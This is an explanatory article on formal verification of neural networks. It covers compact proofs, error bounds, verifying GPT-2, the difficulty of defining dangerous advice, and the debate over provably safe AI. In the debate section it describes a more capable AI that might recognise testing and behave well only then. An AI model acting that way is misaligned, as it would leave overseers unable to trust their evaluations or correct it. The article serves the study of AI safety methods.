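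Even a tiny unexplained part of the network can ruin a proof. In the matrix that determines attention, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. But that matrix is the product of several others, and a proof that approximates each of them separately has to assume that their small errors reinforce one another. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude too large. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up in practice.

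A wrong explanation can't invalidate such a proof, because the verifying program returns a correct minimum for any weights. A poor explanation only lowers that minimum, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge how good an explanation is.

Wu and colleagues later applied the approach to networks trained on problems from abstract algebra, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. People still had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers with a single list of features. The bound on the description's error grows from layer to layer:

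`error(l) ≤ K × error(l − 1) + new error`

Here `K` is the largest factor by which layer `l` can multiply a difference. If `K` is 2 for every layer and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve. The paper obtains meaningful bounds for individual blocks of neurons, but not for a whole language model, even a small one that writes children's stories.

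In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked whether networks that researchers use to explain GPT-2 match it. Both attacks and the verifier's bounds showed that the mismatch grew in later layers. Retraining one explanatory network reduced the certified mismatch by about 90%. Yet of the 20 features most active on the original input, only two or three provably stayed among the most active when the input varied. They think this is partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. They had to verify each layer separately because current verifiers can't follow a set of inputs through the full model.

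Another approach replaces the network with a simpler machine. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a transformer with a finite automaton that has numerical weights, and tests how well the two match. If they match well, engineers could reason about the automaton instead, much as they do about a conversation design. So far, the formal guarantees cover only a restricted type of transformer.

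### What to prove

Even with a verifier that could handle the largest models, someone would still have to write down the property. For a chatbot that must never give dangerous advice, it might look like this:

`for every prompt p and every possible reply r: not dangerous(p, r)`

The property "the chatbot never gives dangerous advice" is literally false for any model that samples from its full vocabulary. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any text, including dangerous advice, has some chance of appearing. The property must either allow a small probability of failure or be limited to services that always pick the most probable token.

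Defining `dangerous` is much harder. Two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol are a normal dose for most adults but could harm a toddler, and the conversation may not reveal who will take them. A function that reads only the text can't be right in both cases, so it fails Ferrando's condition for an exact monitor, and having the network's weights doesn't help.

A developer could use another network to classify what is dangerous, but the proof would then cover only the dangers that network detects. The developer could instead ban certain internal features. But in one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, the most active features for a request about growing a pathogen related to "culture" in the biological sense. After a small rewording of the request, the most active features related to workplace culture.

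*SoK* states that "verification presupposes a specification". None of the 121 works it reviews on fact-checking and related fields formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form or how to correct a published verdict. Researchers have routinely automated other steps, such as justifying a verdict, without stating what would make the result correct.

Some properties can be stated without defining danger. Robustness, as in the GPT-2 tests, requires only that the answer stay the same, but a model that gives the same bad advice for every wording of a question meets that requirement. Rules about exact strings are also easy to define, but an output filter can enforce them without a proof. A proof about the network would be most valuable for the properties that nobody knows how to define.

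### The dispute over guarantees

Some researchers think AI safety needs proofs anyway. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control AI more capable than people. Such an AI might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so people could have an untrusted AI search for it. Dalrymple and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model.

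Sceptics doubt that anyone can supply the first two. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns a model of the world, not the world itself. For a medical chatbot, that model would have to include what patients do with the advice. The technical results also support the sceptics, since the bounds are loose even for GPT-2.

Advocates can answer that nobody needs to verify the language model itself, because the model could write a conventional program or a plan for a machine, and a verifier could check that instead. They also don't insist on certainty, because a proved limit on the probability of harm would be useful too. This is a good answer for jobs with precise requirements, and the monitors for tool calls already work in a similar way. It is much less convincing for a chatbot that gives advice, because the chatbot's output is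 the advice itself and there is no program to check instead.

One compromise is to give up worst-case guarantees. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how unexplained errors typically combine instead of assuming that they all reinforce one another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates the average output of simple, untrained networks from their random weights. This takes less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. If the method works for trained models, it could help estimate rare failures, though not rule out attacks.

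AI systems that find proofs have made part of the advocates' case much stronger. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof that the program Lean had checked, so people don't have to trust the AI that found it. Similar systems might write the compact proofs that researchers have had to write by hand, or discover the explanations behind them. But they can't prove a false claim, such as "GPT-2 predicts the same next token after any change of synonym." There may also be no short proof to find if small errors cancel for no describable reason.

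An AI could draft a definition of dangerous advice too. Lean could then check a proof about a given network that uses this definition, but people would still have to decide whether the definition matches what they mean by dangerous.
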